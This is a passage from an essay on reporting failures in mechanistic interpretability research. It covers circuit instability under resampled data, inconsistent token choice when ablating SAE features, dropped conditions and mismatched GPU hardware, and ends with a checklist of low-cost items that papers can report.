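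Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found a larger mismatch when he reimplemented a published detector for SAE features that respond to a single token. He followed its exact specification, but his version found only 41% to 44% of the reported share of such features, and he couldn't explain the difference.

### A single operating point

A circuit depends on the examples and settings of the search, so a paper that reports one circuit shows the result for only one combination of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the circuit changes across repeated searches, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters.

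For each task, they made 100 new datasets by sampling examples from the original with replacement, and ran the search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share 72% of their edges, so more than a quarter of each circuit changed even though the method and the source of the examples stayed the same. If two methods find circuits that differ by this much, the choice of examples could account for the difference.

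Part of this instability comes from the gradient estimates. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between inputs by about half its average size, while the variation in EAP's estimates often exceeded their average. An estimator with twice the relative variation needs four times as many examples for the same precision, so comparing the methods on equal numbers of examples gives exact patching an advantage in precision. EAP uses so little compute per example that it can easily make up for this by running more examples.

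A method's settings can also change which circuit it finds. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two ways of averaging scores and choosing replacement values, using a task in which the model must continue a sentence with a later year than the one given. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and they shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). They were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. If a paper reported only one of these circuits, readers would not know that the other existed.

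Some of the low overlap is due to differences in circuit size, since a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 can't have an overlap index above 0.36. The results for the Mary-and-John task are less informative. All seven circuits found there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so the low overlap is between circuits that don't reproduce the model's behavior.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.8 when they share 89% of their edges.

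### Equal settings, unequal measurements

Two steering vectors with the same nominal strength can have different realised strengths. Similarly, the same rule for choosing a token can select different tokens for different SAEs. Researchers often test an SAE feature by removing it at the token where it is most active and measuring the change in output, but each SAE's own activations determine which token that is.

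Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each, so that a given feature has the same origin in all six. On Gemma-2-2B, two of these SAEs selected the same token for a given feature only 13.9% of the time. SAEs released by Google agreed more often, but still on only 30% to 48% of matched features.

Following this rule can make a difference between tokens look like a difference between SAEs. In Noël's experiment, 7.6% of the variation in measured effects seemed to come from differences between SAEs on particular features. That share fell to nearly zero when he measured every SAE at the same tokens. On Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% when he chose the shared tokens another way.

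Correcting for the length of the removed vector can also reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained SAE's features with equally rare features of a random one. Removing the trained features changed the output 0.68 times as much as removing the random ones, but 1.69 times as much per unit of vector length. For small changes, though, KL grows with the square of the length, so a vector twice as long still scores about twice as high after dividing by length. A paper should report both the raw effect and the length, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

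### Dropped inputs and mixed hardware

Dropping cases is often unavoidable, as when no scaling factor brings a patch to the required KL. The number dropped shows how much the average could be hiding. Li and colleagues tested whether heads selected on letters also matter for questions about written reports. Their transfer ratio divides the effect of these heads by the effect of heads selected on the reports themselves, after subtracting the effect of random heads from both. The ratio is meaningless when the bottom number is close to zero, so they left out such conditions and gave the counts:

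| Model | Average ratio | Conditions included | Average if the rest were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.557 | 12 of 12 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.520 | 11 of 12 | 0.477 |
| GPT-2 | 0.438 | 9 of 12 | 0.329 |

The last column is a stress test, since the missing ratios have no reliable value and could be negative. The order of the models doesn't change, but GPT-2 falls further behind. Without the counts, a reader would have no reason to trust GPT-2's average less than the others.

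It also helps to know what kinds of cases a comparison leaves out. Measuring at shared tokens left Noël with 55% of the features on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B. When he used more text, the SAEs disagreed more about the newly included features than about the rest, so his figures for the damage done by the usual rule are probably too low.

Running-time comparisons depend on hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on the GPUs reported in papers at three leading language-processing conferences. The median setup had a theoretical peak of about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025. A new method timed on the 2025 setup could appear up to about 14 times as fast as a baseline that needs the same computation, if the baseline's time is copied from a paper that used the 2020 setup.

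The estimates of 22.6 and 37.5 hours for IDEEA and fine-tuning have a small fault of this kind. The time per setting is for an L40S GPU, while the preparation times are for an L40, which is slower. The totals are accurate enough to show that the difference is much less than 180-fold, but not to give an exact ratio.

### How common are these failures?

I found no estimate of how often interpretability papers have these seven failures. The nearest evidence is Noël's audit of five papers that remove single SAE features and measure the effect. Four didn't state which token they used, and the fifth used a hand-picked one. Noël stresses that he could check only what the papers report, and says his own first draft had the same omission. The audit can't be used to estimate a rate for the field because it covers only five papers, all chosen for using one technique.

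A 2026 paper on causal claims in interpretability, *Position* for short, audits ten papers for whether they disclose the assumptions behind such claims, but it doesn't cover budgets. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit papers seldom report uncertainty, but they give no count.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that evaluates interpretability projects by running their code. Consistency checks failed 27.3% of the time and execution checks 60%, often because of missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. Some of the projects were replications by AI agents, so these aren't failure rates for published papers.

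Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the share giving both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. Some of these papers may not have needed a GPU, so the share that omitted these details may overstate the reporting failures. But of 240 papers they read that did report using GPUs, only 38.3% contained any information about consumption, such as running time or number of runs. Language-processing papers seem to leave out compute use often, and interpretability papers are probably similar.

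### A checklist and its cost

| Report | Failure it prevents | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for preparation, tuning and evaluation separately, and what nobody logged | cost left out | almost none with a log |
| Every setting tried for each method, and the one chosen | untuned baseline | almost none |
| The source of each baseline score | copied baseline score | almost none, but a rerun takes compute |
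| Scores at all settings tried | single operating point | almost none, but new settings take compute |
| Measured lengths, KL, edges or tokens | unmatched realised values | small, since KL needs one unmodified pass per prompt |
| Cases attempted, dropped and scored | dropped inputs | almost none |
| GPU model and number, batch size and passes | mixed hardware | almost none |

Most items on the list are numbers researchers already have and only need to write down, so small groups can report them without the staff and hardware of larger laboratories. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science, makes a similar point about reproducibility appendices, which take little work once the experiments are finished. But researchers will only have these numbers if they keep a log from the start. Nobody can reconstruct IDEEA's exploratory runs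 now, for example.

The figures from Chen and colleagues also suggest that money isn't the main obstacle to reporting hardware. Papers with industry authors reported much more powerful GPUs, but were only 1 percentage point more likely to state the GPU model and how many were used (95% interval −2.5 to 4.5). Industry participation is a rough measure of a group's resources, and the result doesn't cover the expensive items.

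The time a stability check takes depends on the method. Zhang and Wang timed EAP on GPT-2 small at 1.6 seconds for 100 examples, so searching 100 resampled datasets would take under three minutes. With ACDC, at roughly seven hours per search, it would take about a month. A group that can't run 100 searches could run three and report the overlap, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did with ACDC on the copying task.

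The objection is strongest for baseline reruns and wider searches. Giving ITI 45 settings instead of 9 on all six of IDEEA's models would have taken another 108 GPU-hours, or 9% of the reported total. That is a modest addition for Wang and colleagues, but could be too much for a group with one GPU. Such a group can still match budgets by limiting its own method to the number of settings it can run for the baseline. If it has already run more, it can estimate the expected best of nine from its existing scores, although the formula assumes that the settings were sampled at random, not taken from a grid.
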